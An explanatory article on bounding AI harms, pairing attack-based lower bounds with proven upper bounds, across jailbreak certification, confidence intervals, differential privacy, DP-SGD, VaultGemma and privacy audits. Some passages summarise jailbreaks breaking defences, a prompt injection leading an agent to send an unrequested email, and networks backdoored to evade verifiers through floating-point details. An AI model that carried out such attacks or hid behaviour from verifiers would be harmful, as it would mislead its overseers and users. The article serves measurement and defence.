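# Attack-derived lower bounds and proven upper bounds in AI safety claims

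## Bounding a harm from below and from above

Many AI safety claims concern a quantity, such as the probability that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer or the amount that a trained model reveals about the people in its training data. Researchers usually can't compute this quantity exactly, but they can bound it from below with a successful attack and from above with a mathematical proof. Privacy researchers routinely compare how much their attacks extract from a model with a proven upper bound. Researchers in other areas do this less consistently, and many safety claims rest on attacks alone.

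### A heater with two sensors

Suppose a small program controls a heater by reading two sensors, and an attacker can push each reading up or down by at most one unit. Call the two errors x and y, and let the extra heat they cause be

h(x, y) = max(0, x + y) + max(0, x − y).

The attacker can cause at least 1 unit of extra heat, because trying x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 gives 1 + 0 = 1. An analyst can show without running any attacks that the total never exceeds 4, because neither x + y nor x − y ever exceeds 2. The most extra heat the attacker can cause is therefore between 1 and 4 units.

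The attacker can do better by trying x = 1 and y = 0, which gives 2 units. The analyst can also do better, because they allowed y to be +1 in one term and −1 in the other, although y has only one value at a time. If both terms are positive, y cancels and the heat is 2x, which is at most 2. If only one term is positive, it is at most 2 by itself. The maximum heat is therefore exactly 2 units.

The largest extra heat is the *harm quantity* in this example: the number that the claim is about, with larger always worse. The *threat model* states what an attacker may see, change and know, which here comes to the two readings and the limit of one unit on each. A *lower bound* is a value that the harm quantity demonstrably reaches or exceeds, usually because an attack worked. An *upper bound* is a value that the harm quantity provably does not exceed, under stated assumptions. The *gap* is the distance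 between the two. In symbols, if A is the set of attacks that the threat model permits and h(a) is the harm that attack a does, the harm quantity is

H = the maximum of h(a) over all a in A

H is the supremum of h(a), the harm caused by attack a, over all attacks in the set A. Any one attack gives a lower bound on H, because h(a) ≤ H. Proving an upper bound U requires an argument that covers every attack in A.

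The gap between the heater's bounds fell from 3 units to zero, although the heater itself did not change. A weak attack accounted for one unit and a loose proof for the other two. No one could have worked out that split from the figures 1 and 4 alone.

The analyst's first argument was loose but *sound*. A method is sound if its guarantees are always true when its assumptions hold. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) applies this to verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of a neural network. Whenever a sound verifier returns "true", the property is true. A sound method may still fail to confirm something true, as the bound of 4 fails to confirm that the heat stays below 3. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A *vacuous* bound is true but gives no useful information, such as "the probability is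 at most 1".

### Which way the bounds point

From here on, bounds are on harm. Much of the literature bounds safety instead, and then every direction flips.

The main case is work on robustness, which typically reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every permitted small change to the input. Successful attacks give an upper bound on this share, and proofs give a lower bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for reading handwritten digits whose robust accuracy was at most 48%. One verifier certified 22% of the inputs, and a combination of two verifiers certified 36%. The corresponding harm, the share of inputs on which the network is wrong or an attacker can make it wrong, is therefore at least 52%, and at most 78% by the single verifier or 64% by the combination. The network was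 unchanged, so the 14-point drop in the upper bound came from the better proof.

The same conversion works for *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models. It bounds the probability of a *safe* answer when the tester adds randomly chosen jailbreaks (text meant to get a model past its safeguards). For one prompt to Qwen3-4B, the safe probability lay between 0 and 0.2087, so the probability of harm lay between 0.7913 and 1. For another, the safe probability lay between 0.7913 and 1, so the probability of harm lay between 0 and 0.2087. Only one bound is informative for each prompt. The bounds come from 50 jailbreaks sampled per prompt, and they apply only to the collection those jailbreaks were drawn from.

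### One success against any number of failures

A lower bound on worst-case harm means that some attack does at least that much harm, while an upper bound means that no possible attack does more. One successful attack is enough to prove a lower bound, even if the attacker found it by luck, by brute force or by a method that nobody understands, as long as other people can repeat it. Failed attacks don't prove an upper bound, because each one rules out only a single attack among possibly infinitely many. A test with no successful attacks gives a lower bound of zero, which was already known before the test.

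Failed attempts prove that no attack works if they cover every possible attack. Someone who has tried all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock knows that no code opens it. Testing every prompt on a language model is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. A run of failed attacks can mean little when it leaves most prompts untested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences for language models, most of them first published with near-zero attack success. Stronger attackers broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

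Attacks can also test proofs. If a lower bound exceeds a supposedly proven upper bound on the same quantity, the analysis or the software contains an error (or, where the attack result is statistical, the sample was unlucky). *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) gives this as a reason to attack algorithms that already have a privacy proof. The proven bound may be looser than necessary, and bugs in the derivation or the code may make it false.

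### Rates and worst cases

What sampling can do depends on whether the harm quantity is a rate or a worst case.

A rate is a probability under a fixed distribution. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study one such rate, the probability that a model's answer to one fixed prompt, up to a fixed length, is harmful according to a fixed *oracle*. The oracle is the rule or classifier that decides whether an output counts as harmful. The model's word choice is partly random, so each run produces a draw from the distribution that the claim is about. Harmless draws count as evidence just as harmful ones do, so sampling bounds a rate from both below and above.

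A worst case is a maximum over attackers. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes true privacy leakage as a maximum over all pairs of datasets that differ in one record and over every test an attacker could apply to the algorithm's output. Trying some datasets and tests can only raise the lower bound, so the upper bound has to come from a proof.

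A model might refuse every dangerous request unless the prompt contains one particular string of twelve lower-case letters, in which case it always complies. There are about 9.5 × 10^16 such strings. A tester who tries a million of them at random will almost certainly see a million refusals, and can then correctly say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on random strings is below about three in a million. But in the worst case the model is certain to fail, and no practical amount of random sampling would reveal this.

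Many quantities combine a rate with a worst case. Robust accuracy, for example, is the share of inputs on which a model is correct even under the worst-case small change. Another is the highest probability of a harmful answer that any prompt can produce. An attacker who has chosen a prompt must still sample the model's answers to estimate how often it works. These samples give a lower bound on the highest probability, at some confidence level, provided that they are drawn after the prompt was chosen. Reusing the samples that led the attacker to choose the prompt would bias the estimate upward.

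### What a clean test run is worth

If testers draw n independent answers and find k harmful ones, the *Clopper-Pearson interval* gives an exact confidence interval for the unknown probability of a harmful answer. At 95% confidence, its lower limit is the probability at which k or more harmful answers would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer would. Five harmful answers in 100 give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%, and one in 100 gives 0.025% to 5.4%. A single harmful answer proves that the probability is above zero but is little evidence of how far above.

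The 95% describes the procedure: over many repeated tests, at least 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value. A confidence limit can therefore be wrong by chance even when every assumption holds, whereas a sound bound cannot be false while its assumptions hold.

Safety testers often care most about the case with no failures at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% limit U is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

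(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so U is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting a series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credited it to Hanley and recommended it for n above 30. Some authors, including Nazeri and colleagues, keep the two-sided convention even when the count is zero. They use 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n.

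| Clean trials | 3/n | One-sided 95% limit | Two-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.62% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | 0.368% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.030% | 0.037% |

Showing a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that an auditor needs 2,995 human documents, with no false alarms, to show that a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags fewer than one human document in a thousand. For driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the same formula with miles as the trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate for human drivers in 2013, takes 275 million miles without a death. Small tests give only loose limits. In one of the experiments by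 Nazeri and colleagues, a budget of 1,000 generated tokens produced no harmful output, and the resulting interval ran from 0 to 0.264. By the formula, an interval that wide corresponds to about a dozen answers.

The usual error bar, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down when a test finds no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the bar shrinks to a point and suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) raises this problem for language model benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper-Pearson, which is exact but conservative, meaning wider than it needs to be. For an upper bound on harm, though, the extra width errs on the safe side.

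All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that the tester fixed their number in advance. A tester who continues until the results look good needs a sequential method. *Two Conformal Constructions* also warns that documents with a common author or a common ancestry of prompts may not count as independent, and Bowyer and colleagues find the same problem with clusters of questions about a single passage. A hundred paraphrases of one jailbreak may count as far fewer than a hundred independent trials. The limit also applies only to the distribution from which the trials were drawn. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, clearly separates proven guarantees from statistical ones. It proves bounds for each single prompt and uses Clopper-Pearson intervals only to generalise from a sample of prompts to the distribution they came from.

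### Five conditions for a two-sided claim

A claim can have both a lower and an upper bound if it meets five conditions, each of which goes unmet somewhere in current practice. It needs a defined quantity, a defined set of attacks, a demonstration of harm that others can check, a proof that is feasible and not vacuous, and bounds that refer to the same system and threat model.

The quantity to be bounded is often poorly defined. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Early jailbreak research matched substrings in the answer, and later research mostly leaves the decision to another language model. Testers can always fix an oracle and bound the probability that it labels an answer "harmful". Some of the oracles of Nazeri and colleagues check for a short list of forbidden words, such as the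 names of three acids. This makes the quantity definite, but the oracle counts a refusal that names an acid as a harm and misses a working recipe that uses different words.

A statement about all attacks needs a definition of which attacks it covers. For image classifiers, researchers agreed on simple limits, such as a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel. These limits never captured everything an attacker might do, but they gave researchers a definite set of attacks to prove bounds for. Attackers of language models can role-play, write very long inputs or spread a request over many turns, and some threat models also let them retrain the model. It is also unclear which inputs should count, since a user can ask a model to repeat a harmful text. The set of attacks can be large as long as it is clearly defined. Differential privacy, the standard proven limit on leakage, covers every test that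 anyone could run on an algorithm's output. Rando and colleagues compare six research areas and mark bounding the attacks as a problem in five. The exception is membership inference, where an attacker guesses whether a given example was in the training data. This partly explains why privacy has both lower and upper bounds while jailbreaks mostly do not.

A lower bound is only as reliable as the evidence that the harm happened. Anyone can check the heater example by putting x = 1 and y = 0 into its formula. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. If the aim is to make the agent send an email that its user never asked for, a log records whether it did. It is harder to verify that a model has given dangerous instructions. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when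 its content is harmless, and that attackers can fool these judges. Human judges who are not experts cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. If the judge is wrong, the supposed lower bound may be higher than the actual harm.

A proof can take too much computation to complete, or its bound can be too loose to be useful. Exact verification is NP-complete even for common simple networks, so in the worst case the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods give looser bounds. A classifier that does well on tests can still be hard to prove anything about. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) studied classifiers that screen for harmful prompts, and the one built on Llama-3.1-8B had the best test score but was the hardest to prove anything about. Even a completed proof may rule out very little. Differential privacy states its limit as a number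 ε, which means that one person's data can make an outcome at most about e^ε times as likely, aside from a small allowance δ. Modi and colleagues observe that private training on a standard image benchmark has needed an ε of about 8 to get past 80% accuracy, which allows one person's data to make an outcome about 3,000 times as likely.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because both bounds can be correct but apply to different networks. Verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where rounding makes the result depend on precision and the order of operations. In single precision, for example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only such deployment details trigger. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, producing proofs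 that held for the real-number network but not for the deployed one.

The two bounds can also assume different attackers. According to Modi and colleagues, standard privacy proofs cover an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model during training, whereas a realistic attacker often sees only the final one. If the attack uses only the final version and the proof covers the stronger attacker, the bounds still enclose the harm either attacker could do, because the stronger one can do everything the weaker one can. However, part of the gap between the bounds then comes from the difference between the attackers. If instead the attack uses the intermediate versions and the proof covers only an attacker who sees the final one, the lower bound can exceed the upper bound even though both are correct.

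## The proven limit on privacy leakage

Differential privacy compares two runs of a randomised algorithm, one with a person's record in the data and one without it. When the algorithm trains a model, its output is the model's weights. If both runs produce any given model with similar probability, even careful study of the model reveals little about whether the record was in the data.

### The definition

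Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, restate the standard definition. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come entirely from the algorithm's random choices. For a given δ, the harm quantity is the smallest ε that makes the inequality true in every case. A privacy proof gives an upper bound on this ε.

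Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, but researchers define that difference in several ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) describes three: one dataset may have an extra record, a different record in the same place, or a blank where the other has a record. Replacing a record is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm that guarantees ε = 1 for additions and removals may guarantee only ε = 2 for replacements. Two published values of ε are comparable only if they use the same definition and the same kind of record.

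The δ allows for rare outcomes in which the factor e^ε doesn't hold. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, warns that the same δ can allow an algorithm to exceed the limit slightly on those outcomes or to expose a record completely. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise outputs nothing, satisfies the definition even at ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 10^-5, it would publish about ten of them. The standard advice is therefore to make δ much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

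The guarantee holds regardless of what else the attacker knows or how much computing power they have. It also holds after any later processing of the output, so if a model's weights satisfy the definition, its answers to prompts and any compressed copy of it do too.

### What ε allows an attacker

Suppose an attacker sees a model and has to decide whether Alice's record was in the training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that they say "yes" when it was, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that they say "yes" when it wasn't. Let E be the set of models for which they say "yes". The definition then becomes

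TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The same inequality must also hold for the models on which the attacker says "no", with the two datasets swapped:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every possible attack on every pair of neighbouring datasets satisfies both inequalities. The table shows what these inequalities allow when δ is close to zero. Its last column assumes that Alice's record was in the data with probability one half.

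| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.01% FPR | Highest share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 0.027% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% | 0.074% | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 29.8% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of the people absent from the data as present can correctly identify at most 2.7% of those who are present. At ε = 8, the permitted ratio between these rates, e^ε, is so large that the bound rules out almost nothing at a 1% false positive rate. It still restricts an attacker who must keep the false positive rate to 1 in 10,000.

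### Training with clipping and noise

To make a training run private, a developer could train normally and add noise to the finished weights. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, explain why this works badly. Nobody has a useful, tight account of how a neural network's final weights depend on one example, so the noise would have to cover the worst case and would destroy the model. They limit each example's influence during training instead. Their method, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure of improving a network in many small steps. Each step works as follows:

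1. The algorithm draws a random batch, including each of the N examples independently with the same probability q.
2. For each example in the batch, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on that example changes as each weight changes.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. A longer gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to length C, while a shorter one stays as it is.
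4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

With C = 1, clipping leaves an ordinary example's gradient of length 0.4 unchanged and shortens a very unusual example's gradient from length 20 to length 1. Removing either example changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1. If σ = 4, the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of 4, so a shift of 1 is hard to detect. Clipping only the batch's average gradient, as developers often do to stabilise ordinary training, would not limit each example's influence in this way.

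### Adding up the steps

A training run has thousands of steps, each of which reveals little. *Composition* is the rule for combining the limits on separate steps into a limit on everything they reveal together, and *privacy accounting* is the calculation that applies it. In the simplest version of the rule, both parameters add up, so an (ε₁, δ₁) step followed by an (ε₂, δ₂) step is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. This remains true if the second step depends on the result of the first, as it does in training.

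Adding the ε values of all the steps gives a sound but very loose bound, because the noise in different steps partly cancels the attacker's evidence. In a run of 100 steps with σ = 10, where every batch contains the whole dataset and a total δ of 10^-5 is split equally between the steps, each step has an ε of about 0.45, and addition gives a total of about 45.

*Rényi accounting* gives a much lower total. It measures the difference between the output distributions P and Q on neighbouring datasets by the Rényi divergence of some order α > 1,

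D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. Mironov proves that a limit ρ₁ on this divergence in one step and a limit ρ₂ in the next combine to ρ₁ + ρ₂, provided that α is the same. At the end, the analyst converts the total ρ into ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), trying many values of α and keeping the best result. In the example, each step costs α/200 and the run costs α/2. The best choice is α ≈ 5.8, which gives ε ≈ 5.3.

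A *trade-off function* keeps more information. For each false positive rate, it gives the lowest false negative rate that any attack can achieve. Dong and colleagues build a version of differential privacy directly on these curves. For Gaussian noise, the curve depends only on a number μ, and the attacker's task is as hard as telling from a single draw whether a normal distribution with variance 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) notes that a step with limit μ₁ followed by a step with limit μ₂ has a combined limit of √(μ₁² + μ₂²). Each step in the example has μ = 0.1, so the run has μ = 1, which Dong and colleagues call borderline private. Converting the curve exactly gives ε ≈ 4.4.

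The totals of 45, 5.3 and 4.4 all describe the same training run. Converting between methods can cause some of the looseness. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that the usual Rényi definition uses only orders above 1, which makes the resulting trade-off function looser than necessary.

Random batches lower the total further, because the attacker doesn't know which steps used Alice's record. If a step is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the examples in its batch, and ε is small, it is roughly (qε, qδ)-differentially private for the whole dataset. Abadi and colleagues calculate ε for a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10^-5. The best earlier composition theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34. Their moments accountant, which is closely related to Rényi accounting, gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run, lowering the permitted ratio from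 about 11,400 to 3.5.

### What the proof assumes

According to *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), the standard proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model and may also know the network's design, its initial weights and every training example except the one in question. Abadi and colleagues also let the attacker control the rest of the training data.

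The proof covers the worst possible data, including a record whose gradient has the maximum length C at every step and points in a direction that no other gradient shares. Most real records stand out much less.

The proof also requires batches to follow the sampling scheme it assumes. Abadi and colleagues assume that each example enters a batch independently, but note that developers usually shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches for efficiency. Finally, the code must clip every gradient correctly and draw fresh noise of the right size, and faulty implementations can leak more than the proven limit. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) verifies the composition and conversion rules with a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step. This rules out errors in those theorems, but a training program can still apply them wrongly.

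The pessimistic assumptions make the proof much easier. If the attacker already has the model from the previous step, the only unknowns in the next step are which examples enter the batch and what noise the algorithm adds. The analyst knows both distributions exactly, so can calculate the privacy leakage without understanding the network. Clipping limits each example's effect for any loss function (the formula for the model's error). Because the proof covers all possible data, the analyst doesn't have to model the real data.

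To prove a better bound for an attacker who sees only the final model, the analyst has to work out how an example's effect on one step changes all the later gradients. Researchers have done this for restricted kinds of loss function, which generally exclude those of modern neural networks. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) shows that no better bound can hold for every loss function. Its proof constructs a loss function that stores the information from every earlier model in the final one, which then leaks as much as the whole sequence. A better bound for realistic attackers therefore has to rely on some property of the loss functions that developers use.

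### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the proof compares training on that sequence with training on a blank in its place. An attacker with a 1% false positive rate can therefore detect a given training sequence at most 7.4% of the time.

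Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. Google used the 13-trillion-token dataset of the earlier Gemma 2 27B. If all of it went into sequences of this length, there were about 13 billion sequences, each with roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch. The noise is smaller than the largest gradient that a single sequence can contribute, so the guarantee relies heavily on this random sampling. Google's developers first loaded the data in a simpler way, then switched to random sampling to get a better guarantee. They padded small batches and cut large ones short to keep the size constant, and their privacy accounting covers this.

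On the same estimate, δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, and the standard advice is to set it far lower. However, the algorithm never publishes a sequence outright, and with Gaussian noise the limit fails gradually. The privacy protection made VaultGemma considerably less capable. It scored 11.2 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without this protection.

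Google also tested whether the model had memorised its training text. The team took about a million samples from across the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They looked for exact matches and for continuations within 10% of the original by edit distance, and found neither. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation. If the samples were independent, finding no matches in a million trials puts the memorisation rate on this test below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. That limit applies to typical training text under one way of prompting. It doesn't measure ε, which requires an audit that tests whether chosen examples are detectable.

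The guarantee protects each sequence separately, even when several contain the same text. Google's data mixture could include one document up to seven times, and the report states that repeated sequences count as separate records. For seven identical sequences, the simple rule multiplies ε by seven. This raises an ε of 2 to 14, which permits a ratio of about 1.2 million. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that this multiplication is too pessimistic and derives the exact limit for δ = 0. The limit applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1 that measures how well a model knows a text, and it bounds how much training on the text can raise that average. At ε = 2, the formula allows an increase of 0.76 for one copy, 0.86 for two and more than 0.999 for seven, so even the exact limit rules out almost nothing for seven copies.

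Facts that appear in different words on many pages are also outside the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it will generally be able to provide information that many training sequences contain. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one record where the data clearly maps to users. VaultGemma's training mixture, in which preprocessing split long documents and packed short ones together, didn't clearly map to users. The guarantee covers only the original training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses VaultGemma to study what happens to sensitive data that a developer adds later.

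*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The protection should be weakest for such repeated text. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma generated the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model without differential privacy. In one case, VaultGemma completed the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that is practically impossible to guess. The researchers couldn't confirm which passages were in VaultGemma's training data. Their results are compatible with the limit of ε = 2 per sequence, because that limit applies to the effect of a single copy.

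## Measuring leakage with attacks

A privacy audit gives a lower bound on ε. The auditor attacks the training algorithm many times, counts the successes and calculates the bound from the counts.

### The audit procedure

The definition of differential privacy covers every possible record, so the auditor can pick one that is easy to detect. This planted record is a *canary*. For an image classifier it might be a photograph of a cat with the label "lorry", because a model is unlikely to give that label unless it trained on the canary. The audit then has six steps:

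1. The auditor fixes a dataset and a canary.
2. They train n models on the dataset alone and n models on the dataset plus the canary, with fresh random choices each time.
3. They run a membership inference attack on every model. A simple attack computes the model's loss on the canary and answers "yes, it was there" if the loss is below a threshold.
4. They count the "yes" answers. The share among models that trained on the canary estimates the true positive rate (TPR), and the share among the other models estimates the false positive rate (FPR).
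5. They compute a lower Clopper-Pearson limit on the TPR and an upper one on the FPR, each at 97.5% confidence. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold with at least 95% confidence.
6. They put the two limits into ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The formula comes from solving the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ for ε. The "no" answers give a second formula, ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)). It uses the same two limits, so the auditor can report the larger result without lowering the confidence level.

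Suppose n is 1,000 and δ is 10^-5, and the attack outputs "yes" for 300 models trained on the canary and 10 that weren't. The raw rates, 30% and 1%, would give an ε of 3.4. But the lower limit on the TPR is 27.2% and the upper limit on the FPR is 1.83%, so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least 2.7.

An auditor needs to choose the threshold on different models from those used to estimate the error rates. If the auditor tries many thresholds on the same models and keeps the best one, its result will be partly due to luck. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, avoided this by training 500 models of each kind to choose the threshold and another 500 of each kind to estimate the error rates.

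### How the number of runs caps the result

Suppose the attack is perfect, answering "yes" in all 1,000 runs with the canary and in none of the 1,000 runs without it. The lower limit on the TPR is 0.025^(1/1000), or 99.63%, and the upper limit on the FPR is 0.37%. The audit's lower bound on ε is then ln(0.9963/0.0037), or about 5.6. No attack can produce a higher bound with this many runs, even if the algorithm publishes the canary in full and its true ε is infinite.

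| Runs in each condition | Highest ε the audit can report at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

Ten times as many runs add only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to the largest ε an attack can demonstrate. With a perfect attack, reporting an ε of 8 takes about 11,000 runs in each condition.

With 500 runs in each condition and 99% confidence, the largest ε that Jagielski and colleagues' audit could give was 4.54. They trained small networks with clipping but no noise, so the true ε was infinite. When every run started from the same initial weights, the attack made no errors and the audit gave that maximum. When the initial weights varied by the usual random amount, it gave between 0.10 and 0.79, depending on the clipping limit. An audited ε of 0.10 can therefore come from an algorithm with no privacy guarantee.

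The proof for DP-SGD holds for any initial weights, so an auditor may also choose weights that help the attack. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) did this for an attacker who sees only the final model. On a sample of 1,000 handwritten digits, the attack gave a lower bound on ε of 7.21, compared with a proven upper bound of 10.

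### Audits with many runs

Most of the early progress came from better canaries. Clipping limits the length of each example's gradient, so giving a canary a very large gradient helps little. Jagielski and colleagues found that a standard poisoning attack, which puts a white square in the corner of some training images, gave a lower bound of at most 0.11 on pictures of clothing, even without noise. They instead designed a canary whose gradient points in an unusual direction. To build it, they found the direction in which the training data vary least, placed the canary along it at a typical distance, and gave it the label the model considered least likely.

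The auditors inserted one, two, four or eight copies of a record into the training data. Several copies are easier to detect than one, but differential privacy allows k copies to leak k times as much, so the auditors had to divide the result by k. On a dataset of shopping records with a proven upper bound of 4 on ε, this audit gave a lower bound of 0.46, while an earlier membership inference attack on ordinary records gave 0.04.

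In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker everything that the privacy proof permits, including sight of every training step and control of the whole dataset. The attack worked best with an empty dataset, so each model trained either on the canary alone or on nothing. The resulting lower bound almost reached the proven ε, but the attack took thousands of training runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs, the same method gave a lower bound of less than 1, while the proven ε was 8.

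The 2023 audit came much closer on ordinary data, with only two training runs. Its canary is a gradient that the auditor inserts directly into training. It is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals the clipping limit. At each step, the auditor reads that coordinate from one noisy sum that includes the canary and one that doesn't. After rescaling, the two sets of readings follow normal distributions with the same spread and means of 0 and 1. A run of 2,500 steps provides 2,500 readings of each kind, whereas the older audits get one observation from each trained model.

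The second change is in the conversion. Suppose one step with Gaussian noise has an ε of 1 at δ = 10^-5. At a false positive rate of 23%, the best possible attack has a true positive rate of about 31%, which the usual formula turns into an ε of only 0.3. The formula gives 1 only at a false positive rate of about 1 in 18,000, and measuring such a rare error takes an enormous number of observations. Nasr and colleagues use the trade-off function of Gaussian noise instead:

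μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

FNR is the false negative rate, 1 − TPR, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on a standard normal curve. Any threshold gives roughly the same μ, so the auditor can use the rates of common errors to infer the rates of rare ones. The auditor then converts μ into an ε for one step and uses composition to get the total for the run. In a test on the worst-case dataset, this approach matched the proven ε with 1,000 observations, while the usual formula needed 100 million.

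| Proven ε on CIFAR-10 | Audited ε, usual formula | Audited ε, trade-off function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 |

The usual formula is valid for any algorithm, but the Gaussian formula behind the improvement is valid only if the noise behaves as the auditor assumes. For example, an algorithm that reports a secret bit correctly 73% of the time and flips it otherwise has an ε of about 1. An auditor who assumed Gaussian noise would convert the same error rates into a μ of about 1.23 and, at δ = 10^-5, report an ε above 5.

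Modi and colleagues point out that several audits with nearly tight results extrapolate from Gaussian curves and test several hypotheses on the same observations. Both practices can inflate the lower bound. Nasr and colleagues concede that using the same data to choose the threshold and compute the bound makes the bound "technically not valid", though they argue that this hardly matters with Gaussian noise and many observations. Their figures for DP-SGD are good estimates of leakage but weaker evidence than strict lower bounds.

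### One run with many canaries

Even two training runs are too many if each costs millions of dollars. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to get a valid bound from a single run. The auditor prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, they score every canary, for example by how well the training updates align with its gradient. They guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may decline to guess about the rest.

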